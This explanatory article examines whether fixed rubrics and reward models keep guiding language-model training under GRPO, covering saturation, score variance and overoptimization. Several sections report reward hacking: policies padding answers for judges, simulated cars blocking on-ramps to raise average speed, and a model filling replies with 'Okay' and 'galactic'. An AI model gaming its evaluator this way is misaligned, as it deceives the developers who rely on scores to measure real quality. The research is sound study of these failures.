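# Can Fixed Evaluation Criteria Keep Guiding a Learning Policy? Static and Adaptive Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

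## What does it mean for an evaluator to discriminate between responses?

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt and receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Large language models first learn to predict text from an enormous collection of documents (pretraining). Developers then make them useful to people through further training (post-training), which includes reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model the format of following instructions; preference fine-tuning, which fits it to what people like; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through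 ChatGPT, belongs to preference fine-tuning.

This kind of reinforcement learning needs an evaluator, meaning whatever scores the responses. The model being trained is the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Developers often choose the evaluator before training and leave it unchanged, while the policy changes at every step. Several recent papers argue that a fixed evaluator stops being useful as the policy improves, and propose evaluators that change too. To judge that argument, we need to look at how a training step uses scores, because the policy learns only from the differences between them.

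### One step of training

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a typical procedure to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions from medicine and science. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, known as a response group, which differed because the model picks its words partly at random. A second language model scored each response, and the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) used the scores to adjust the policy's weights.

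GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which drew 64 responses per question. It converts each response's reward r into an advantage A:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it scored above its group's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative. The absolute level of the scores doesn't matter, so a group that scores between 0.2 and 0.4 produces the same advantages as one that scores between 0.7 and 0.9, if the pattern within the group is the same. A clipping rule limits how much a single step can change the probabilities, and a penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from its starting point.

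*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) derives why only score differences matter in training. It treats the sampled responses as the policy's only options, with probabilities that add up to one. The expected score is then the sum of each response's probability times its score. Moving a small amount of probability ε from response j to response i changes the expected score by ε × (score of i − score of j). If the two scores are equal, the expected score doesn't change, so the evaluator provides no training signal for favoring either response.

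### Three kinds of evaluator

A reward model is a neural network that scores responses to predict which of two people would prefer. Its developers train it on many pairs of responses with recorded preferences, adjusting it to give the preferred response in each pair a higher score. A fixed reward model's weights don't change after training, so it continues to reflect the tastes of the people who compared the responses and remains limited by the range of responses they saw.

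*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit, independently checkable criteria for assessing a model's outputs. In the most transparent version that Gunjal and colleagues tested, a judge (another language model) decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. They gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. If a rubric has two essential criteria, one important and one optional, a response that meets all but the important one scores 2.3 out of 3.0, or about 0.77. A fixed rubric keeps the same criteria and weights, and usually the same judge and instructions. Even then, the same response can get different verdicts on different occasions, so *RubricCraft* (2026) regrades the same outputs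 as a separate test of stability.

With a verifiable reward, a program computes the score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) checked mathematical answers against known results, ran code through a compiler, and added a reward for the right format. It did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it found them susceptible to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving its work. The program and the reference answers stay the same. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is formally a rubric with a single criterion.

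All of these evaluators leave something out. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward model reduces varied human judgements to one number, that an AI judge has its own blind spots, and that a check on the final answer ignores how the policy reached it. The score is always a proxy reward, standing in for a quality that nobody can measure directly.

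A language model whose weights never change can still write new rubric criteria at every step, based on the policy's latest responses. Such an evaluator counts as adaptive rather than fixed because its standards change in response to the policy.

### Spread and order

Suppose the policy has written four responses whose true quality we know, and three evaluators score them. The numbers in brackets are the GRPO advantages.

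| Response | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.8 (+1.34) | 0.2 (−1.34) | 0.9 (0) |
| Second | 0.6 (+0.45) | 0.4 (−0.45) | 0.9 (0) |
| Third | 0.4 (−0.45) | 0.6 (+0.45) | 0.9 (0) |
| Worst | 0.2 (−1.34) | 0.8 (+1.34) | 0.9 (0) |

For A and B, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224 under the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of the squared deviations by the group size. Some implementations use another convention and get slightly smaller advantages. For C, the advantage would be zero divided by zero, so in practice a small constant is added to the denominator to keep the result at zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.

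An evaluator discriminates between responses to the extent that its scores differ across the responses the current policy produces. This is separate from validity, which is how well the order of the scores agrees with the true order of quality. Evaluators A and B discriminate equally, but A ranks the responses correctly and B ranks them in reverse, so training with A improves the policy's responses and training with B worsens them just as strongly. Evaluator C gives every response the same score, so the policy learns nothing from it on this prompt.

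The literature does not always distinguish spread from order. *Rubricon* (2026) uses "discrimination" for giving higher scores to better responses, which covers both. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the standard deviation of a rubric's scores and takes a high value to mean that the rubric separates strong responses from weak ones. That does not follow, since A and B in the table have exactly the same standard deviation. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) is stricter and accepts a criterion only if its verdicts vary across responses and correlate with a correct final answer. The second condition needs information from outside the scores. *RubricCraft* likewise warns that a rubric's quality "cannot be read off the scores it produces", and it tests agreement with human judgement separately from discrimination.

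In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of ranking accuracy and score variance separately. They made one reward model that ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave scores so close together that their variance over the policy's responses was only 0.111. An ordinary reward model, trained on the policy's own responses, ranked just 66% of such pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.630. True quality, measured by a stronger reward model as a common and cheap substitute for human judges, rose considerably more slowly under the perfectly accurate model than under less accurate ones. High variance was not enough either. Among publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it ranked responses poorly and true quality did not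 rise to match.

The first of these results applies less directly to GRPO, because Razin and colleagues used an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation. In their algorithm, squeezed scores meant small updates. GRPO's division undoes an even squeeze within a group, so scores of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 produce exactly the advantages in column A. But the division also enlarges mistakes. If a quirk of the judge gives four equally good responses scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, the last response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The policy therefore learns nothing from a group of exact ties, but a near-tie produces large advantages whether the small difference in scores reflects quality or noise. According to *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, reward models and AI judges are often unreliable in close comparisons.

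Discrimination also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues show that the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* that a group of responses may score nearly the same either because the rubric misses real differences or because the responses are very similar. Only the first is a fault in the evaluator. Scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so their method also measures how varied the responses are.

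### Two claims about fixed evaluators

Ding and colleagues argue that fixed rubrics become worse at telling a policy's responses apart as the policy improves, and that this leads to "reward saturation and potential hacking". These two claims need separate evidence.

A fixed evaluator loses discrimination as the policy improves, because more responses meet every criterion, until a whole group gets the same or nearly the same score. This saturation leaves the policy with little to learn from. *RARE* (2026) counted the initial criteria on which all eight responses in a group had at some point received full credit, and the count rose more steeply later in training. Uniformly low scores have the same effect, and Ding and colleagues expect them early in training, when the policy is still too weak to meet a demanding rubric.

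The other claim is that a fixed evaluator loses validity. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including responses that score well for bad reasons, such as padding that a judge counts as thoroughness. The evaluator scores any given response as it did before training, but the policy now produces responses that the evaluator would have scored wrongly from the start.

Fixing one of these problems does not necessarily fix the other. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it for criteria that split the group of responses. If a share v of the responses meets a criterion, the reward is v × (1 − v), which is largest when half of them do. Reversing every verdict changes the sign of every score gap but leaves this reward the same. For example, a criterion earns 0.1875 whether three in four responses meet it or one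 in four. A rubric writer trained on this reward alone could therefore end up like evaluator B as easily as like evaluator A, so the method adds a second reward for agreeing with an existing quality ranking of responses.

Making an evaluator's scores more valid can also stop it from discriminating between responses. A developer may find that a criterion rewards padding and delete it, which makes the scores more valid. But if every response meets the remaining criteria, all the responses now get the same score, which turns evaluator B into evaluator C.

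Saturation can even cause a loss of validity. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important and one optional, with the weights used by Gunjal and colleagues. Early in training, the essential criteria determine most comparisons. Later, all four responses in a group meet the first three criteria, and two of them also meet the optional one. The scores are 1.0 and 0.9, and the GRPO advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the responses had differed on an essential criterion instead. The optional criterion now determines the whole update despite its low weight, and if a policy can satisfy it with padding, training will favour padding.

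### Selection, training and co-adaptation

How much either failure matters depends on how the scores are used. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes three processes that people tend to conflate when discussing reward hacking.

The simplest use of an evaluator's scores is selection. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses, an evaluator scores them, and the user receives the top one. The model does not change. Only the order of the scores matters, so an evaluator that overrates every response by the same amount still picks the same one. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, however close together its scores are. Selection can still go wrong when the evaluator overrates some rare kind of response. If the model produces that kind once in 200 attempts, it will appear in about 8% of pools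 of 16 responses and more than 99% of pools of 1,000. But n limits how far the selected responses can drift from the model's ordinary ones, since the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for a pool of 16.

Training against an unchanged evaluator differs from best-of-n sampling because its effects accumulate. Each update alters the policy that generates the next group of responses, so a type of response that was once rare can become common. In training, the spread of scores matters as well as their order. There is no ceiling like the one for best-of-n, only any limits set by the KL penalty and the length of the run. Both claims about fixed evaluators concern training, so evidence from best-of-n sampling bears on them only indirectly.

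In the third process, the evaluator also changes in response to what the policy has learned to do. Wahi calls this co-adaptation, while many papers that propose it as a training method call it co-evolution. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version in 2024 because "the old reward model may not be sufficient to supervise the current policy model". It did not specify whether the old model had stopped separating responses or started ranking them wrongly. Ding and colleagues offer co-adaptation as the remedy for both failures, but Wang and colleagues count it among the causes of reward hacking, because a policy and an evaluator that keep adjusting to each other can settle on shared blind spots.

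## Why does a fixed evaluator give a weaker signal as the policy improves?

A fixed evaluator can lose its signal even if every score it gives is correct. As the policy improves, it produces fewer of the poor responses that used to stand out, so the scores within a group become more similar.

### Score gaps and updates

The derivation in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* applies to every small update, including those that change the probabilities of more than two responses. The probabilities of the sampled responses must still add up to one after an update, so every small update is a combination of transfers of probability between pairs of responses. The score gaps between responses therefore determine which updates improve the expected score and by how much.

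A criterion that every response meets raises all the scores equally, so it adds nothing to the differences between them, however large its weight. A rubric can therefore lose its signal one criterion at a time while the average score keeps rising.

### One yes-or-no criterion

Suppose an evaluator checks a single criterion, and each of the policy's responses to a prompt meets it with probability p. A response scores 1 if it meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, so the variance of the scores is p(1 − p). Two randomly chosen responses get different scores with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 and 9.5% at p = 0.95. The table shows the effect on groups of eight responses.

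| Pass rate p | Variance | All eight fail | All eight pass | Scores differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 66.3% | about 0 | 33.7% |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 16.8% | about 0 | 83.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | about 0 | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | about 0 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | about 0 | 92.3% | 7.7% |

The table is symmetrical. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the variance within a group is zero both when every response passes and when every response fails. A demanding criterion can therefore give a weak policy early in training as little signal as an easy criterion gives a strong policy later.

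At p = 0.05, the policy still has almost everything to learn about the criterion. If one response in a group of eight passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38, which strongly reinforces the rare success. At p = 0.95, by contrast, most groups with mixed results contain a single failure, which gets −2.65. Training then mostly removes rare mistakes, and even perfect compliance would raise the average score by only 0.05. *RARE*, which replaces saturated criteria during training, keeps those on which all responses score low because they may describe a requirement the policy has yet to meet.

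Whether a group ties also depends on its size. At p = 0.95, all the responses pass in 44% of groups of 16 but in only 4% of groups of 64. *RARE* tested this on its own data by drawing subsets from groups of eight. Subsets of four wrongly appeared saturated 13.2% of the time, and subsets of six 4.7% of the time.

Rubrics with many criteria saturate more gradually. If a rubric has ten independent criteria, each with a pass rate of 0.95, the chance that none of them distinguishes between any responses in a group of eight is about 1.7%. But on average, only three or four of the ten do. The policy keeps updating, but fewer criteria determine the updates as it improves.

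### Low variance and slow learning

Razin and colleagues prove that low variance in a reward model's scores slows learning. To raise the average of any reward, including true quality, by a chosen amount, training needs time at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's scores over the starting policy's responses, averaged across the training prompts. Making V 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The reward model's accuracy does not appear in the bound.

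The proof builds on an earlier result that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, shrinks towards zero as the variance does. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink as well, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins, and the policy stays in a flat region for a long time.

A perfectly accurate reward model has low variance if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write, even if its scores for very unlikely responses differ widely. Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes true quality rise arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it rise fast. The inaccurate model does this by scoring one good response far above all others. The guarantee of fast improvement is weaker if the starting policy rarely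 writes that response.

For the same reason, the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose X and Y are both excellent responses, but one reward model scores only X highly and another scores only Y highly. A policy that sometimes writes X but almost never Y will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. In experiments with several small language models and four public reward models, the reward model that raised true quality the most varied with the starting policy.

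The theorems rest on simplifying assumptions:

- The policy turns its network's outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models normally do.
- Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from sampled responses.
- The results about accuracy and about different policies assume a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each complete response. In a real language model, learning about one response also affects others.
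- V is the variance at the start of training. To apply the theorem to a later stage, one has to treat the policy at that stage as a new starting point.

The last assumption matters most here, because the theorem shows what happens if the variance is low but does not show that variance falls as a policy improves.

The experiments relax the other assumptions, and their results fit the theory. Across six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true quality after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Six models is a small sample, and Razin and colleagues built one of them to be accurate with low variance, which helps explain the negative correlation.

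The reward model's training data also mattered. A model trained on the policy's own responses had a variance of 0.630, while one trained entirely on responses from a standard dataset had a variance of 0.314, even though the second was more accurate on that dataset (76% against 63%). A policy that changes during training may likewise move away from the responses that its reward model learned to tell apart.

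*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* tested this more directly. It trained a rubric writer on an initial policy's responses and used the resulting rubrics to improve the policy. A second round of training on the improved policy's responses made the rubric writer better at matching known preferences, while a second round on the initial policy's responses sometimes made it worse. The improved policy also gained more from the updated rubric writer than from the earlier version, although the updated one had received more training overall.

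### Dividing by a small standard deviation

GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which is a design choice. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three popular algorithms that handle the standard deviation differently. For pass-or-fail scores, the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation with GRPO's division and to the variance without it. When the number of passes in a group of eight rises from four to seven, the standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.33 and the variance from 0.25 to 0.11. The division therefore reduces the loss of signal, but it cannot help when every score in the group is the same.

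The drawback is that rescaling magnifies noise in near-ties, and this problem grows as the responses become more alike. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus a random error. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. Early in training, the true quality of the responses in a group has a standard deviation of 0.20, so errors account for about 6% of the variance in the scores. Later, the standard deviation of true quality has fallen to 0.03, so errors account for 74%. If the algorithm only subtracted the mean, the later group's advantages would be about 3.5 times smaller. GRPO rescales both groups to the same spread, so the later update is as large as the earlier one but mostly reflects the judge's errors.

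*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error in GRPO's estimate of the update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the reward variance on that prompt. Halving the variance doubles this minimum error, and sampling twice as many responses brings it back down.

Experiments support the concern when scores are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that removing the division improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but had little effect when they were sparse and noise-free. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also used finely graded scores, and in a single diagnostic comparison, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak.

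Even a real difference between answers can be too trivial to justify a full-sized update. *Learning When to Think* (2026) discusses a scheme that rewards correct answers slightly less when their reasoning is longer. When every answer in a group is correct, their rewards differ only because of length. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then turns small differences in length into advantages as large as those between right and wrong answers, so training shortens the reasoning instead of teaching the policy to solve harder problems.

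More separation between scores is therefore not always better. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that reward models often give different scores to responses that should tie. Its method estimates how uncertain the reward model is and groups responses whose scores are too close to distinguish. This removed many false distinctions, with a modest loss of real ones. On three benchmarks of mathematics and instruction following, training with the grouped scores was never significantly worse than training with the raw scores, and was often much better.

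Larger advantages do not improve performance by themselves either, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) warns. The paper calculates what happens if a developer adds artificial failures to a group in which every response is correct. With eight correct responses, adding one failure gives each correct response an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight gives each 0.97. The scores still contain no information about which of the eight correct responses is best.

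### How quickly rubrics saturate in practice

In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in simulated apps, such as following certain artists on a music service. They compared their method, which writes new criteria during training, with a fixed rubric of 21 criteria. Part of the fixed rubric was close to saturation before training began. When they scored 720 attempts by the untrained model, the failure rate ranged from 81.8% for protecting secret values to 2.8% for using only the allowed tools. If failures were spread evenly across tasks, a group of six attempts would all pass the easiest criterion 84% of the time and all fail the hardest one 30% of the time.

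When Gandhi and colleagues trained on the fixed rubric, the average pass rate reached the mid-90s within about 25 of the 100 steps and stayed there. They conclude that the reward stopped distinguishing between attempts long before training ended. The average alone does not establish this, because if the 21 criteria were independent and each had a 95% pass rate, there would nearly always be some difference between six attempts.

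The evidence is stronger about the steps within each attempt. One version of the method uses the verdicts to decide which steps deserve credit, and this only works if an attempt passes some criteria and fails others. With the fixed rubric, the share of attempts without such a mix rose from 23.6% in the first ten training steps to 91.9% in the last 25.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured ties within groups directly in *EvoRS*, which proposes revising the whole scoring system during training. To see what happens when the system stays fixed, they collected responses to writing prompts from a model before training and after 120 steps of training with fixed rubrics. They scored both sets twice, once with a checklist of separate requirements and once with a continuous scorer that rates how well a response satisfies each item.

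| Measure | Checklist, before | Checklist, after | Continuous, before | Continuous, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.878 | 0.945 | 0.645 | 0.785 |
| Standard deviation within a group | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Groups with no variation | 18.8% | 53.1% | 50.0% | 34.4% |

The checklist saturated as the theory predicts, and more than half of its groups ended in exact ties. The continuous scorer's average rose, but its scores spread out and fewer groups tied. A fixed evaluator's signal therefore does not always weaken as the policy improves. The result depends on how the evaluator turns its judgements into scores, and a scorer whose average is still well below the maximum has more room to separate good responses.

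In *RARE*, which trained models to write video scripts, the number of saturated criteria rose more steeply later in training. The rubrics were changing during these runs, so the count shows how a policy outgrows its initial criteria, but not how saturation would progress under a fixed rubric.

A single tied group is also weak evidence that a criterion has stopped being useful. *RARE* rechecked 940 cases in which it had replaced saturated criteria by sampling eight new scripts for each prompt from later versions of the policy. All eight met the old criteria in only 56.0% of cases at the end of the first pass through the data, and in 66.3% at the end of training. Many of the replaced criteria could therefore still have separated some responses.

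### When a tie is correct

Responses with the same score can still differ in quality. In one example from *RARE*, eight scripts received full marks for including the elements the prompt asked for. A new criterion then scored whether the story made causal sense. One script kept full marks because its ending explained the earlier clues. Another scored zero because it revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure but left the supernatural events unexplained. The original criterion was accurate, but it did not measure the remaining differences between the scripts.

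A verifiable reward can correctly produce tied scores. If every response in a group solves a mathematics problem, an answer check scores them all the same, and the group gives GRPO no learning signal. The pass-rate table applies to this check as it does to a rubric criterion, and Razin and colleagues note that their analysis does not depend on where the rewards come from. But the check is as valid as it was before training and would still reject a wrong answer. The problem has become too easy for the policy, so a developer can keep the check and supply harder problems.

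## How does a policy exploit a reward model that no longer changes?

A fixed reward model can also become inaccurate while its scores are still well spread, because training leads the policy to produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

### Old comparisons, new responses

A reward model learns which features preferred responses tend to have from comparisons of responses written by people or an earlier version of the policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on those responses and on the trained policy's responses. Training the policy can widen this gap by leading it to commonly use styles, lengths and formats that were rare in the comparison data.

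Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a hypothetical example in which longer answers are always better in the comparison data, so the reward model learns to reward length without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data and gets higher scores for them, even though the extra length no longer helps. Other accidental patterns in the data can have the same effect. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to score responses with apologies highly.

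The policy can exploit such an error without recognising it, because small advantages compound over many updates. If 1% of responses initially have a quirk that the reward model overrates, and each update raises the odds of the quirk by 5%, then 57% of responses have it after 100 updates and more than 99% have it after 200.

Scoring errors alone do not explain why quality falls, though. If a score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution, then the expected quality of a response that scores s points above average is

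s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

above average. With variances of 1 and 0.25, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1.6 points better. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues therefore reason that when quality falls as the score rises, something else must be happening. They mainly blame the shift to unfamiliar responses, which changes the relation between score and quality.

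### A proxy for the starting policy only

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy. The correlation only has to hold for behaviour the base policy shows, so the two rewards can differ by any amount on other behaviour.

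One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The true aim is to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the policy trained on average speed used its cars to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, which raised the average speed even though the cars on the ramps stood still indefinitely.

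Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much the original correlation can guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. If training raises the proxy by g, the true reward changes by at least

(1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy scores follow a normal distribution. A policy that writes only the top-scoring quarter of the base policy's responses has g = 1.27 and χ² = 3, so its true reward must rise by at least 0.29. A policy that writes only the top 1% has g = 2.67 and χ² = 99, and the formula gives −4.1. The proxy has improved twice as much, but the correlation no longer rules out a large loss.

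Such losses occur with language models. In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37. After training on the proxy with no penalty for moving away from the base policy, the median true reward over five runs was 9.16.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this process. Instead of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to define true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the proxy and gold scores. As the proxy score rose, the gold score first rose and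 then fell.

They fitted a curve to the gold score for each method. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, whose gold score they set to zero:

- **Best-of-n sampling:** gold score = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the initial gain, β sets how quickly the gain erodes with distance, and each method has its own values. Here is the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.1:

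| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting value at d = 10. These values are only illustrative, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues used at most 60,000, which gives a distance of about 3.2. If β were 0.2, quality would peak at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses, and the peak would be half as high.

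The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, compared with twice for best-of-n. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula more strictly. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

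Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, they were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. That comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the evaluator.

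Later work found the same pattern in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods well. A curve with the best-of-n form fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall in quality is stronger than the evidence for either formula.

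### Would more comparisons solve the problem?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, the true qualities of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so no method can do better than pick the best of those 2M. Its expected quality grows only in proportion to √(log M). Doubling the gain therefore requires raising M to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

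The experiments agreed with the theory, which might have been too pessimistic because real reward models generalise from one response to another. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Peak quality followed the predicted curve closely, although for the smallest proxy a curve in log M fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted responses from an unchanged model, so the result may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning. It suggests that more data postpones the peak, but that each further delay requires a steeply increasing amount of data.

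### "Okay" and "galactic"

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from full training runs in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They mainly study Dynalize, a method that adds penalties during training, but for comparison they also trained with a frozen reward model alone. The policy was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and each run lasted 200 steps.

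In one task, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. In the other, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model, from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), was trained on Reddit votes. Both reward models correctly predicted about 78% of held-out human preferences. During training, Baldo and colleagues tested the policy on two outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench Creative Writing for stories.

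| Benchmark | Scale | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval | 1 to 6 | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | 0 to 100 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |

The reward models' own scores kept rising while the benchmark scores fell.

The responses show what the policy had learned. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of traces that named the Reddit forum behind the story prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

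A reward model that scores each reply without seeing the policy's other replies cannot detect that the policy opens too many of them with "Okay". A single such reply does no harm, and a psychologist might reasonably prefer it to the alternative. Baldo and colleagues therefore also trained the policy on longer exchanges with a simulated patient, in which the reward model could see the policy's earlier replies. The benchmark score still rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model on examples of the bad habits did not prevent the decline either.

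The story task also shows how a policy can move outside the range of its reward model's training data. Fein and colleagues had excluded stories longer than 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, from that data. They had also balanced it so that the longer story in a pair won only about half the time. Balancing removes a general preference for long stories, but a reward model cannot learn from it how to judge stories beyond the limit. In the run with Dynalize, the language model that looked for suspicious habits was already flagging high-scoring stories of well over 2,000 words at step 25.

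They had also checked their reward model on machine-written stories. For each of 40 prompts, they generated 64 stories with GPT models and asked people to compare the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. People tended to prefer the higher-scoring story. But choosing among 64 stories from an unchanged model corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 3.2, and the policy's habits cannot compound, so a reward model can pass this test and still be a poor guide over 200 steps of training.

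### How far can a benchmark stand in for quality?

All these measurements of "true" quality come from other automatic evaluators, which also make mistakes. Gao and colleagues show this with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the highest-scoring response was a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the right answer. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model on their "true" reward because they found that a policy could hack that reward too.

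A benchmark can expose reward hacking if its mistakes differ from the reward model's. The policy never trains on the benchmark score, so training doesn't directly push it to exploit the benchmark's weaknesses. When both scores rise, the cause may still be a bias that the two evaluators share, such as scoring long answers too highly. If the reward rises while the benchmark score falls, at least one of them is wrong about the new responses, and reading those responses can help show which.

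*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) compared its benchmark's AI judge with four psychologists. When two models had talked to the same simulated patient, the judge and the psychologists' average agreed on which model had done better 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Pairs of psychologists agreed between 53% and 76% of the time, so the judge is about as reliable as an individual expert, but the experts often disagree. The paper also found the simulated patients too cooperative and notes that the benchmark remains a proxy for whether patients get better.

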